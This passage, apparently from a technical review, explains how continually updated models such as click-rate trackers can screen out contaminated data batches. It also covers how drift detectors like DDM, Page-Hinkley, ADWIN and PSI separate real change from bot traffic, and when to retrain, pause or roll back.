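Discarding a whole update can waste the useful part of it. *UP-MOPD* (2026) studied this in a language model that was learning to answer medical questions. The check used gradients to predict how each update would affect an "anchor" loss tied to the original model. One version of the training rejected 645 updates that would have lowered the medical loss but raised the anchor loss. It averaged 59.15 on eight benchmarks, almost the same as the 59.13 without the check. Another version adjusted such updates instead of rejecting them and averaged 60.03. These updates came from a conflict between two goals, not from bad data,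 so the experiment doesn't show that adjusting updates would work against bots.

A trial update test becomes less reliable when an operator can keep retrying it. If a harmful update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, an operator who tries 20 independent harmful variants has a 64% chance of accepting at least one. *CARVE* (2026) describes a system for chip design that admits a new model only if it beats the base model by a set margin on separate cases. The system doesn't allow another attempt after a rejection.

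Trusted data also go out of date. After a real change in behaviour, a correct update can raise the loss on older examples and so fail the test.

### Keeping summaries in place of old data

A statistical test can check a batch against the current model without needing a separate trusted set. In *Renewable Online Expectile Regression for Heterogeneous Streaming Data with Abnormal Batches* (September 2026), Cao and Wang add such a test to renewable estimation, which updates a regression model without storing past data.

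Cao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Renewable estimation in linear expectile regression models with streaming data sets*, explain the basic method. Suppose a model predicts an outcome y as a weighted sum of p inputs x. Near its minimum, the loss on all past data is roughly bowl-shaped. The method stores the lowest point of the bowl, which is the current weights b, and a matrix H that records how steep the bowl is in each direction. When a new batch arrives, the weights become

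b_new = (H + W)⁻¹(Hb + U)

With squared error, W is the sum of xxᵀ over the new batch and U is the sum of xy. The method then adds W to H and discards the batch.

If the model is only an average, H is the number of past examples. After 90,000 showings with a 2% click rate, a batch of 10,000 with a 4.4% rate moves the estimate to 2.24%. The tracker with a learning rate of 0.1 makes the same jump, but here each later batch counts for less because H keeps growing. A bad batch's influence therefore shrinks only in inverse proportion to the total amount of data, whereas in the tracker it halves every few batches.

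For a model with ten inputs, the method stores 110 numbers, however long the stream runs. A model with a million weights would require a trillion, so the method suits small models. Cao and colleagues proved that the method's estimates are as efficient as those from fitting all the data at once, under certain conditions that include a large enough first batch.

Both papers use expectile regression, which gives errors above and below the prediction different weights:

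loss = ½(y − prediction)² × τ if y is at or above the prediction, or × (1 − τ) if it is below

At τ = 0.5, the method estimates the average. At τ = 0.25, outcomes below the prediction count three times as much as those above it, so the estimate is lower. In the earlier example, where nine in ten people watch a video for one minute and the tenth watches for 20, the estimate is about 1.7 minutes instead of 2.9. The sums W and U include these extra weights.

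### Does the model fit the batch?

If the reference weights are right for a new batch, the gradients of its examples should average close to zero. The score statistic compares their actual average, g, with what chance would produce:

Λ = n gᵀC⁻¹g

n is the number of examples in the batch, and the matrix C measures how much the gradients vary between examples. If the batch fits the reference weights and is large enough, Λ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. A test at the 5% level rejects the batch when Λ exceeds 3.84 for one weight or 9.49 for four.

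The table shows the test results for the click-rate tracker with a reference of 2%. The p-value is the chance of a Λ at least this large if the batch fits the reference.

| Showings in the batch | Logged click rate | Λ | p-value | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.2% | 1.9 | 0.17 | Pass |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 6.8 | 0.009 | Reject |
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 135 | Almost 0 | Reject |
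| 100 | 5% | 1.9 | 0.17 | Pass |

The score test needs only the gradients at the reference weights, while other standard tests require fitting a new model to every batch. The earlier paper *Real-Time Regression Analysis of Streaming Clustered Data With Possible Abnormal Data Batches* (Luo, Zhou and Song, 2021) also combines renewable estimation with a test for abnormal batches. Its method handles data with related outcomes, such as repeated measurements of the same person, and the paper applies it to records of car crashes.

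### Rejecting a batch or reducing its weight

Cao and Wang propose two ways to use the test:

- **DReER** rejects a batch whose Λ exceeds the threshold and leaves b and H unchanged. Its reference is the estimate from the first batch.
- **AReER** uses the p-value as a weight, γ. It multiplies the loss on the real outcomes by γ and adds 1 − γ times the loss on artificial outcomes, which are the current model's own predictions. Its reference is the latest estimate.

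Under AReER, the batch with a 2.2% click rate has 17% of its normal effect, and the one with 2.4% has 0.9%.

AReER also reduces the effect of clean batches. When a clean batch fits, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its weight averages one half. But H still grows by the full size of the batch, as if all of it had confirmed the current estimate. Later batches then have less effect than they should.

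Cao and Wang show that the remaining bias is roughly the average of the batches' deviations, each multiplied by its weight. Deviations in opposite directions can cancel, but a persistent bias towards extra clicks remains. To prove this, they assume that errors in past estimates have a negligible combined effect, which is doubtful during a long one-sided attack.

### Results on simulated data

Cao and Wang simulated streams of 100,000 observations and repeated each experiment 200 times. The normal model had an intercept of 1 and coefficients of 2, 1 and 1. In the main test, the coefficients in abnormal batches appear to have differed from these by about 0.4.

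The table gives the mean squared error for the coefficient of 2, in units of 0.01, when 10% of batches were abnormal and τ was 0.25. "Uneven" means the noise grew with some of the inputs. The last column is for a method given a list of the abnormal batches.

| Noise | Batch size | No screening | Rejection | Weighting | Abnormal batches known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 200 | 0.168 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
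| Normal, uneven | 200 | 0.168 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Heavy-tailed | 200 | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.039 | 0.014 |
| Heavy-tailed, uneven | 200 | 0.208 | 0.127 | 0.144 | 0.047 |
| Heavy-tailed, uneven | 2,000 | 0.201 | 0.044 | 0.078 | 0.046 |

The error without screening roughly matches a simple calculation. If a tenth of the data is off by 0.4, the estimate should be off by about 0.04, which gives a squared error of 0.16 in these units. With 30% abnormal batches, the same calculation gives 1.44, nine times as much.

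Rejection worked almost perfectly when the noise was normally distributed and even, because abnormal batches stood out. It did worse with small batches and irregular noise, especially when more batches were abnormal. In a test with uneven, normally distributed noise and a block of abnormal batches in the first 30% of the stream, the error was 0.257 with rejection and 0.066 with weighting. The share of data that DReER kept suggests that it missed some of the abnormal batches.

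Weighting also did better than rejection when deviations were small. When the coefficients in 30% of batches were off by about 0.14, the error was 0.035 with weighting and 0.088 with rejection. Without screening, it would have been about 0.18. These figures are for batches of 200 with even, normal noise. With uneven, heavy-tailed noise, rejection did slightly better, with an error of 0.214 against 0.245 for weighting.

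In another test, the coefficients moved gradually away from their starting values and then returned. The error was 0.016 with weighting and 0.092 with rejection. But Cao and Wang measured error against the starting values, so a model that correctly followed the change would have scored worse. The test therefore counts the drift as contamination and does not measure how well either method adapts.

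Neither method protects against outliers inside accepted batches. In a test with 500 batches and even, normal noise, 5% of outcomes were off by ten standard deviations. The mean squared error for the intercept was 0.218 with ordinary rejection, and adding Huber loss reduced it to 0.006.

### Results on clinical data

Cao and Wang also used 5,875 voice recordings from 42 people with early Parkinson's disease. The model predicted a disease severity score from six voice measures. The first batch combined recordings from everyone's first ten days, and each later batch held one person's recordings. The test data came from the last three, five, seven or ten days.

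Rejection and weighting both predicted better than renewable estimation without screening, and rejection did best as the test period got longer. But unusual patients aren't contamination, so a model that excludes them may predict badly for them even if it predicts well on average.

The coefficients are also hard to interpret. At τ = 0.5, the coefficient for jitter, a measure of irregularity in the voice, was −1.38 without screening, −1.70 with weighting and 0.54 with rejection. Cao and Wang note that the coefficient with rejection has the same sign as the average of the separate batch estimates. But at τ = 0.9, the coefficient was −3.04 with ordinary rejection and 3.23 with the Huber version. Nobody knows the true coefficients, but a reversal this large suggests that the data don't determine them well.

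### How the test goes wrong

A test at the 5% significance level rejects about 25 of every 500 clean batches, even with perfect reference weights. Losing 5% of the data reduces accuracy only slightly. But at one batch every ten minutes, the operator would get about seven false alarms a day.

DReER's false alarm rate can be much higher because the test treats the first batch's estimate as exact. If all batches are the same size, chance errors in that estimate double the average value of Λ. With four weights, a 5% test then rejects about 31% of clean batches on average. Making the first batch ten times the size of the others reduces this to about 7%. In the simplest simulations, DReER kept close to the correct share of the data, so Cao and Wang may have used a stricter level than 5%, but they do not state the level.

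Very large batches can fail over trivial differences, because Λ grows in proportion to n. If the true click rate moves from 2% to 2.01%, a batch of 10,000 showings will almost never reveal it, but a batch of 10 million will fail more than half the time. An operator can avoid this by rejecting only batches that differ by more than a chosen margin, such as 0.1 percentage points. Logging faults can also inflate n. If the service logs every event twice, Λ doubles without any new evidence.

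A test on the whole batch can miss a concentrated attack. The earlier script that added 30 false clicks to one advert in a batch of a million events gives a Λ of only about 0.05. The advert has 50 clicks in 1,030 showings, and testing it separately gives a Λ of about 18. But testing 10,000 adverts at the 5% level produces about 500 false alarms per batch. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the operator would need a threshold of about 21, which this attack doesn't reach.

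### Locked out after a real change

If the first batch is used as a fixed reference, any fault in it stays in the reference. For example, if bots raise that batch's click rate to 4.4%, a later clean batch of 10,000 showings with a 2% click rate has a Λ of about 285. DReER would reject clean batches like this one and accept batches that resemble the contaminated first batch.

In the simulations with abnormal batches at the start of the stream, the first batch must have been clean, because the rejection method's error was 0.005 in the table's units with even, normal noise. If the first batch had been abnormal, the method would have learned the abnormal coefficients and its error would have been about 16.

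A correct reference causes the same problem after a real change. If people start clicking 3% of adverts instead of 2%, each batch of 10,000 has a Λ of about 34. DReER rejects every batch, so it never updates and its reference never changes. AReER doesn't formally reject batches, but it gives the first one a weight of about one in 200 million, so it can also exclude new data permanently.

Cao and Wang acknowledge that their framework assumes fixed coefficients and isn't designed for drift. They suggest that AReER's artificial outcomes could combine the current model's predictions with those of a model fitted to the new batch. This would help the model adapt to real changes, but it would also let in more contamination.

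### Learning when some batches are untrusted

How much damage can bad batches do if the operator screens them as well as possible? Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, studied this for data from many sources. Each source supplies a batch of at least k examples, and up to a share ε of the sources may supply anything at all. The honest sources may differ from the target distribution by up to η. The best possible error is of order

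η + ε/√k

This limit applies even with an unlimited number of batches. It depends on k because a bad batch goes undetected only if it looks like ordinary sampling noise, and larger batches have less noise.

For example, in batches of 10,000 showings with a 2% click rate, chance moves the batch average by about 0.14 percentage points. If screening rejects batches outside that range, and a tenth of the batches are bad, the bad ones can shift the overall estimate by only about 0.014 points. Without screening, bots that control a tenth of the events and click every time would raise the estimate to 11.8%.

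Qiao and Valiant's methods were too slow for large problems. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019) introduced an algorithm that ran in a fraction of a second. In simulations with up to 49% bad batches, it did nearly as well as a method given a list of the bad ones. In *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020), Jain and Orlitsky extended the theory to continuous data and classification. They proved that the harmful batches can be removed while keeping nearly all the good ones, provided there are enough batches and at most 40% are bad. Their most general procedure is too slow to use, but they give a fast version for some simpler problems.

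*Linear Regression using Heterogeneous Data Batches* (2023) notes that no method can reliably return a single correct estimate when most of the data are bad. A method can still return a short list of candidates that includes a good one, and *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) studies this approach for regression. A small sample of verified data could then show which candidate is right.

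These results depend on how the operator groups the data. If bots make up 5% of the traffic in every ten-minute batch, no batch is clean, so the theory offers no protection. If the operator groups the same events by user or internet address, perhaps only 5% of the groups are bad. But each group then has far fewer events, and differences between genuine users raise η. Larger batches don't reduce the error caused by those differences.

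### Quarantine and delayed acceptance

An operator can avoid a permanent lockout by quarantining rejected batches instead of deleting them, then testing them again later. *Self-PU* (2020) uses a similar idea to train a classifier with few labels. The classifier adds examples to a trusted set when its predictions for them are confident. Each time it adds more, it rechecks the set and removes any example whose prediction is no longer confident.

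The operator of a click model might release quarantined batches after six in a row fail the test but agree with one another. If each batch covers ten minutes, a real rise in the click rate from 2% to 3% would enter the model after about an hour, and a 30-minute bot attack would never enter it. The operator must also reset the reference when releasing the batches, or the next batch will fail too.

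A steady bot attack that lasts longer than the wait will also pass. So before releasing the batches, the operator can check a random sample of recent traffic by a method that bots can't easily fool. If the human click rate is still 2%, about 1,800 verified showings put 3% three standard errors away. But verification can be slow. Amazon's more reliable purchase labels arrived about two days late.

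If the trainer uses gradient descent with a constant learning rate and adds quarantined batches after newer ones, the older behaviour gets the most weight.

Renewable estimation with squared error gives the same result regardless of the order of the batches, so the operator can store W and U for each quarantined batch and add them at any time. If an accepted batch later turns out to be contaminated, subtracting its W and U removes its effect exactly. Gradient descent doesn't allow this, because the bad batch changes the weights used to compute every later gradient.

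## Detecting drift and telling it from contamination

Batch screening judges each batch separately. A drift detector tracks measurements over time, so it can catch a change too small to stand out in any single batch. But its alarm doesn't show what caused the change. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, point out that corrupted data and real drift can look alike when a detector monitors the error rate.

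### What to watch, and when the numbers arrive

| Signal | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as device or hour | At once | People responding differently to the same inputs |
| Predictions | At once | The same, because the model computes them from the inputs |
| Weights | After each update | Whether the data that moved them were good |
| Errors | When outcomes arrive | Changes confined to a small group |
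| Calibration | When outcomes arrive | Errors that cancel across groups |

Delayed outcomes postpone detection by about the length of the delay. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested a detector that found a change in P(Y|X) after 1,300 examples when outcomes arrived immediately. A delay of 1,000 examples raised this to 2,300, and a delay of 2,000 raised it to 3,300. Changes in the inputs took no longer to detect, because finding them requires no outcomes.

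Until true labels arrive, analysts can estimate a model's performance from its own predicted probabilities, but Solozobov (2026) warns in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that these estimates are usually too optimistic after concept drift.

Most monitoring methods have little evidence from live systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live production, and 45 reported no formal evaluation.

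### How four common detectors work

**DDM**, the drift detection method, tracks a classifier's error rate p since the last reset and the standard error s of that rate. It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min.

A click classifier that predicts "no click" whenever the probability of a click is below 50% will be wrong about nearly every click and right about everything else, so its error rate is almost equal to the click rate. If the click rate jumps from 2% to 3% after 10,000 showings, DDM takes about 4,200 more showings to declare drift. If the jump comes after a million showings, DDM takes about 29,000, because its error estimate, p, averages over every showing since the last reset.

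**Page-Hinkley** adds up deviations from the average. In the version in datadriftR (2025), a software package, each new value x changes a running sum S to

max(0, αS + x − average − δ)

The allowance δ makes the detector ignore small deviations, and α, which is slightly below 1, gradually reduces the weight of old ones. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, λ.

**ADWIN** keeps a window of recent values. According to *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing*, ADWIN compares the older and newer parts of the window at every split that leaves both parts large enough. If the two parts differ by more than chance would likely produce, ADWIN removes old data. The window therefore grows while the stream is stable and shrinks after a change.

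Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proved limits on ADWIN's rates of false positives and false negatives. When nothing has changed, the chance that ADWIN reports a change at each step is at most a level the operator chooses. At 0.2% and one check every ten minutes, that allows an average of up to about two false alarms a week. A bot attack can also make ADWIN discard its clean history and keep the bots' batches as the new baseline. ADWIN may then report a second change when the bots leave.

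**KSWIN** compares the latest r values with r values drawn at random from earlier in a fixed window, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It reports drift when the gap exceeds √(−ln α / r), where α is now the significance level. This is the rule in *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression*, with the sign corrected. With 30 values in each group and α = 0.005, the gap must exceed 0.42. For clicks, which are either 0 or 1, the gap is the difference between the two click rates, so detecting a one-percentage-point change would take about 53,000 showings in each group. KSWIN is better suited to watch times or predicted probabilities, whose whole distribution can change shape.

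### One detector by hand

The table applies Page-Hinkley to the click rates of eleven batches. Bots contaminate two of them, and later the real click rate rises to about 3% and stays there. To keep the arithmetic simple, the average stays fixed at 2%, δ is 0.2 percentage points and earlier batches keep their full weight in the sum (α = 1). The last two columns give the sums for detectors with thresholds of 2 and 5. Each sum restarts at zero after an alarm.

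| Batch | Traffic | Click rate | Sum, threshold 2 | Sum, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | 2.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Clean | 1.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Bots | 4.4% | 2.2, alarm | 2.2 |
| 4 | Bots | 4.4% | 2.2, alarm | 4.4 |
| 5 | Clean | 2.0% | 0 | 4.2 |
| 6 | Clean | 1.9% | 0 | 3.9 |
| 7 | Clean | 2.1% | 0 | 3.8 |
| 8 | Clean | 2.0% | 0 | 3.6 |
| 9 | Real change | 3.0% | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | Real change | 3.1% | 1.7 | 5.3, alarm |
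| 11 | Real change | 2.9% | 2.4, alarm | 0.7 |

The detector with a threshold of 2 detects the real change in three batches, but it also raises an alarm for each batch of bots. The detector with a threshold of 5 raises no alarm for the bots. It detects the real change in two batches only because most of the bots' contribution is still in the sum. Without the earlier attack, it would need seven batches. A third batch of bots would also set it off.

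No threshold can separate the two causes, because the sum measures only the total excess. Two batches of bots add as much to it as five and a half batches of the real change.

Default settings can be poorly suited to click data. CapyMOA, a library for data streams, sets λ to 50, δ to 0.005 and α to 0.9999. If the detector receives individual clicks and non-clicks, a rise from 2% to 3% adds an average of 0.005 per showing after the allowance, so an alarm typically takes more than 10,000 showings. A rise to 2.4% is smaller than the allowance. Menelaus, another library, detects only increases by default, so it would miss a crawler that lowers the click rate.

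### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI), which is common in finance, compares how two sets of data divide among the same groups:

PSI = sum over groups of (p − q) × ln(p/q)

Here p is a group's share of the new data and q is its share of the reference data. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual interpretation, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one.

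On the evening when phones rise from 50% to 80% of traffic, the PSI is 0.42, which counts as a substantial change even if every prediction is still right. When bots raise the click rate from 2% to 4.4%, the PSI of the outcome is only 0.02, which is usually read as no substantial change. A change in a rare outcome adds little to the index, even when the outcome's frequency more than doubles.

Fixed thresholds also don't account for sample size. According to *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022), when nothing has changed, the PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the two sample sizes. With ten groups and a very large reference set, the PSI averages about 0.18 for a batch of 50 and 0.0009 for a batch of 10,000. A threshold of 0.2 is therefore far too strict for small batches and very lax for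 large ones.

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured false alarms by drawing 30 daily batches from an unchanged census data set. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm.

| Batch size | PSI, threshold 0.2 | KS test, 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The false alarm counts reported for the KS test look too low for its stated 5% level. A daily test at that level on one continuous input should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and testing several inputs should raise more. Operators shouldn't expect counts this low on their own data.

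Calculating a threshold with the right formula avoids the sample-size problem. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) warns against using a formula meant for a fixed reference distribution when the reference is itself a sample. With five groups and two samples of equal size, this mistake raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

### What the benchmarks found

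Oda compared detectors on simulated streams of 20,000 examples with a change halfway through, and on streams with no change. Detection delays are measured in examples and cover only the changes that a detector found.

| Detector | False alarm rate | Missed changes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on one type of stream | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page-Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
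| D3, which sees only inputs | 0% | All changes in P(Y\|X) | 1,000 |
| Oda's two-part monitor | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

Oda then tried to tune the older detectors until they raised no false alarms on unchanged streams. Page-Hinkley achieved this only at a threshold where it missed every change of the type that ADWIN often missed. DDM still raised false alarms at every setting Oda tried.

Oda's own monitor estimates changes in the inputs and in P(Y|X) separately, so its alarms also identify the type of shift. Its perfect score comes from only 40 runs, so its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 9%. Separating the types of shift also wouldn't identify bots, because bots that click on ordinary inputs change P(Y|X) in the log just as real drift does.

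*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* used seven real data sets. The researchers shuffled each one to remove any existing drift, then introduced a change at a random point, with 50 trials for each data set and type of change. They tuned each detector on the other six data sets. The table shows results for a gradual change in which one class took on another's label. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of changes that the detector found.

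| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SEED | 23% | 59% |
| STEPD | 23% | 54% |
| ADWIN | 5% | 27% |
| DDM | 6% | 78% |
| Page-Hinkley | 5% | 5% |
| ABCD(X), which sees only inputs | 0% | 0% |

Even for SEED and STEPD, the best detectors overall, about three in four alarms were false. Precision depends partly on how often real changes occur. Each stream had only one, but real changes may be rare in production too. The benchmark also assumed that outcomes arrive immediately.

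*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten detectors on 16 data sets. ADWIN was among the fastest and the most prone to false alarms, while DDM and Page-Hinkley were slower but raised fewer false alarms. These results conflict with Oda's results for DDM and with Page-Hinkley's poor performance on the seven real data sets.

One reason for such disagreements is that an error-based detector's performance depends on the model it monitors. On one stream, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM averaged 238,456 examples between false alarms when it monitored a simple probabilistic classifier, but only 1,408 when it monitored a decision tree. An operator therefore has to test a detector on the errors of the model it will monitor.

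The same trade-off appears in sales forecasting. In *DriftGuard* (2026), an error-based detector found 92% of changes but took 12 days to distinguish them from ordinary variation. Statistical tests took 6 days and raised more false alarms.

### Does a change in the inputs predict worse accuracy?

A shift in the inputs often doesn't reduce a model's performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) examined fraud data whose inputs shifted over time and found no statistically significant drop in performance in any later period. In Oda's test, the inputs shifted while P(Y|X) stayed the same. Retraining after each alarm used 2,000 labelled examples and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%.

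In *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (2026), a more refined score based on input drift only weakly predicted later changes in a model's error. The rank correlation was between 0.31 and 0.35 on two real data sets, which means the score accounted for about a tenth of the variation in ranks. One of the data sets had only six test periods per run.

One reason is that input tests don't measure how the model uses its inputs. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a simulation in which the KS test and two other methods flagged a shift in an input that the model didn't use and that had no effect on the outcome. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that such false alarms can lead to unnecessary retraining. The method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without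 Labels* (2025) is designed to ignore harmless shifts, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data change.

Input monitors can also miss a drop in accuracy. Solozobov added artificial drift to about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of signals computed without outcomes detected every shift in the inputs, but never detected a change in P(Y|X) when the input distribution stayed the same. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), an input monitor raised few alarms, and they were unrelated to how much the outcome's dependence on the inputs had changed.

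Input monitors are much better at finding broken pipelines. On the seven real data sets, ABCD(X) detected a sudden scrambling of the input columns almost perfectly, and it can do this before any outcome arrives.

### Evidence about the cause

After an alarm, the operator can look for evidence of its cause. In the earlier example, the model predicted 200 clicks from 10,000 showings, but there were 298. The table compares how such a jump would typically look under several possible causes.

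| Cause | Lasts more than an hour | Appears across groups and adverts | Purchases rise too | Extra clicks come from few accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting rise in interest | Yes | Often | Usually | No |
| Half-hour sale | No | No | Yes | No |
| Script attacking one advert | Sometimes | No | No | Yes |
| Large network of hijacked devices | Often | Sometimes | No | No |
| Every click logged twice | Until someone fixes it | Yes | No | No |

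Persistence is the simplest evidence of drift. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, note that a new pattern has to remain stable for some time before a detector can tell it from noise. But persistence can mislead, because the bots that Wikimedia later identified had stayed for months, while real interest in a football match can end when the match does.

Persistence is also weaker evidence of a real change when bot attacks are common. If an operator sees 20 bot attacks for every lasting change in behaviour, and one attack in ten lasts more than an hour, two attacks will pass a one-hour test for every real change, so two-thirds of the jumps that pass will be contamination.

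The **spread** of a change across user groups and items helps to expose a targeted attack. If the click rate has risen by half on phones and desktops, in every country and for most adverts, a script attacking one advert is unlikely to be the cause. However, a real change can be local, as when one product sells out. A logging fault or a new page layout that causes more accidental taps can also affect everything at once. Repeated event identifiers can reveal double logging, but not accidental taps.

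**Trusted outcomes**, such as purchases, are a more direct test of whether the extra clicks reflect real interest. If 5% of genuine clicks normally lead to a purchase, 200 would produce about ten purchases and 298 about 15. Chance could easily explain that difference in one batch, but over four batches the totals would be about 40 and 60, a gap of roughly three standard deviations.

This check has the same weaknesses as bot detectors that rely on purchases. The evidence can arrive days late, many people never buy anything, and some AI agents make purchases. Auditing a random sample avoids some of these problems, provided the auditors can recognise the bots.

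Clicks concentrated in a few accounts or devices are strong evidence of automation. If three accounts produced 90 of the 98 extra clicks, a general change in taste can't explain them. But an attacker can spread clicks over thousands of hijacked devices, and an office or mobile network can put many real people behind one internet address. Counting clicks separately by account, device and address reduces the risk of missing an attack or mistaking real people for one.

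An operator can also check whether individual events look unlike anything in past data. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* found that detectors scoring single examples worked almost perfectly under heavy contamination but fell towards chance as contamination became sparse. Detecting changes in the proportions of ordinary events required different methods. Bots that imitate average users change these proportions, and so does a real shift in the mix of users.

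### Why averages hide a change in one group

*A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) simulated loan decisions and changed the approval rule for one group of applicants. When that group made up 2% of the data, the model's accuracy for it could fall to zero while overall accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. With tuned settings, all four error-based detectors tested, including DDM, worked almost perfectly once the affected group made up about 10% of the data, but none worked satisfactorily on much smaller groups.

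The same thing can happen with clicks. Suppose people who use an app on a television make up 2% of traffic, and their click rate falls from 2% to 1%. The overall rate falls to 1.98%. In batches of 10,000 showings, the overall rate has a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points, so an operator has to average about 440 batches, or three days of data, before the fall reaches three standard deviations. An operator who monitors television users separately needs only about nine batches, or 90 minutes, although each batch has just 200 of their showings.

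*Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) describes a method that finds the relevant groups during training and then compares each group's current performance with its performance in a reference period. The number of groups can be large. Ten inputs with five values each define 50 groups, and combining the inputs in pairs adds another 1,125. As with separate tests for each advert, the operator must accept frequent false alarms or set thresholds that small groups rarely reach. Testing only groups above a minimum size helps.

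### Baselines that absorb contamination

If a detector keeps updating its baseline, slow contamination can become part of that baseline. Suppose bots raise the logged click rate by 0.01 percentage points per batch, and the detector compares each batch with a moving average that gives the newest batch a weight of 10%. The average settles about 0.1 points below the logged rate, which is less than the usual noise in a single batch. The logged rate could double without the gap growing. Against a fixed baseline of 2%, the rise would reach three standard deviations after 42 batches, or seven hours.

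A continually updated model is a moving baseline. In the hand-run example, the detector compared each batch with a fixed 2%. If it had instead measured the gap between the logged click rate and the tracker's estimate, the gap would have shrunk as the tracker learned. After a lasting jump of one percentage point, at a learning rate of 0.1, the Page-Hinkley sum would peak at about 4.95 and never reach the threshold of 5. Missing the change does no harm if it is real, because the model has adapted, but if the extra clicks come from bots, the model has learned them and its errors look normal again.

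A frozen copy of the model provides a baseline that bots can't gradually change. But like a fixed reference in batch screening, it goes out of date after a real change. A replacement trained on the recent log may have learned the contamination that the frozen copy was meant to reveal.

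## Deciding whether to retrain, wait or roll back

After an alarm, a model's operator often has to act before knowing the cause. Suppose the logged click rate rose from 2% to 3% six batches ago. The click-rate tracker has a learning rate of 0.1, and its estimate has risen to 2.47%. The operator can retrain on the latest data, let the updates continue, pause them, or roll back to a version saved before the rise. The table shows the error of each choice in percentage points.

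| Response | Prediction | Error if people now click 3% | Error if bots caused the rise and people still click 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the six batches | 3% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Keep updating | 2.47% and rising | 0.53, shrinking | 0.47, growing |
| Pause updates | 2.47% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Roll back and pause | 2% | 1.0 | 0 |

If the data shifted because of a real change, retraining is the best response and rolling back is the worst. If bots caused the shift, the ranking is reversed. Pausing updates holds the error at about half a point in either case while the operator looks for evidence of the cause.

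### Why retraining on every alarm is risky

Retraining from scratch on a recent window has the same effect as a learning rate of 1. If the window is contaminated, the new model fits the contamination completely, whereas six ordinary updates move the tracker only about halfway there. The retrained model's errors then look normal until the bots leave, when its predictions are suddenly too high. This can set off another alarm and another retrain.

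Even on clean data, false alarms can use up the computing budget. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) simulated streams of 10,000 examples that changed halfway through, with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 retrains per stream. One set of models stayed fixed between retrains, and another also made a small update after every example. The table gives accuracy after the change.

| When the model retrains | Fixed model, sudden change | Fixed model, gradual change | Fixed model, alternating patterns | Model updated after every example, all changes |
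|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a regular schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| When the recent error rate passes a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% | 77.2% |
| When the ADWIN detector raises an alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% | 77.2% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% | 77.4% |

For fixed models, retraining on a regular schedule did better than both kinds of alarm except when the patterns alternated, and there it did worse by a margin that wasn't statistically significant. The error threshold used 66% to 77% of its allowed retrains before the change, in response to ordinary noise. When new models took only 11 steps to train and deploy, it used all of them before the change. Its accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49.3% to 71.7% when the delay was 520 steps, because the system could not start a new retrain during the delay and so wasted fewer of them.

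Rare outcomes made false alarms worse. In 51 of 54 settings on card-payment data with 3.5% fraud, ADWIN used up the whole budget before the change occurred.

The last column matters most for a continually updated model. The model's small updates had already adapted it to the change by the time a retrain could help, so the retraining policy made almost no difference. Dasari used a simple linear model, outcomes that arrived immediately and uncontaminated data. Within those limits, the result suggests that a frequently updated model rarely needs an emergency retrain to cope with drift. Deciding when to stop or undo the updates is harder.

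### Choosing the data to retrain on

A model retrained only on recent data adapts quickly but can lose accuracy on situations missing from those data. In Dasari's test on loan records, continuously updated models did slightly worse when they were also retrained on a schedule (70.2%, against 71.5% without retraining), because each retrain on a small recent sample discarded earlier learning.

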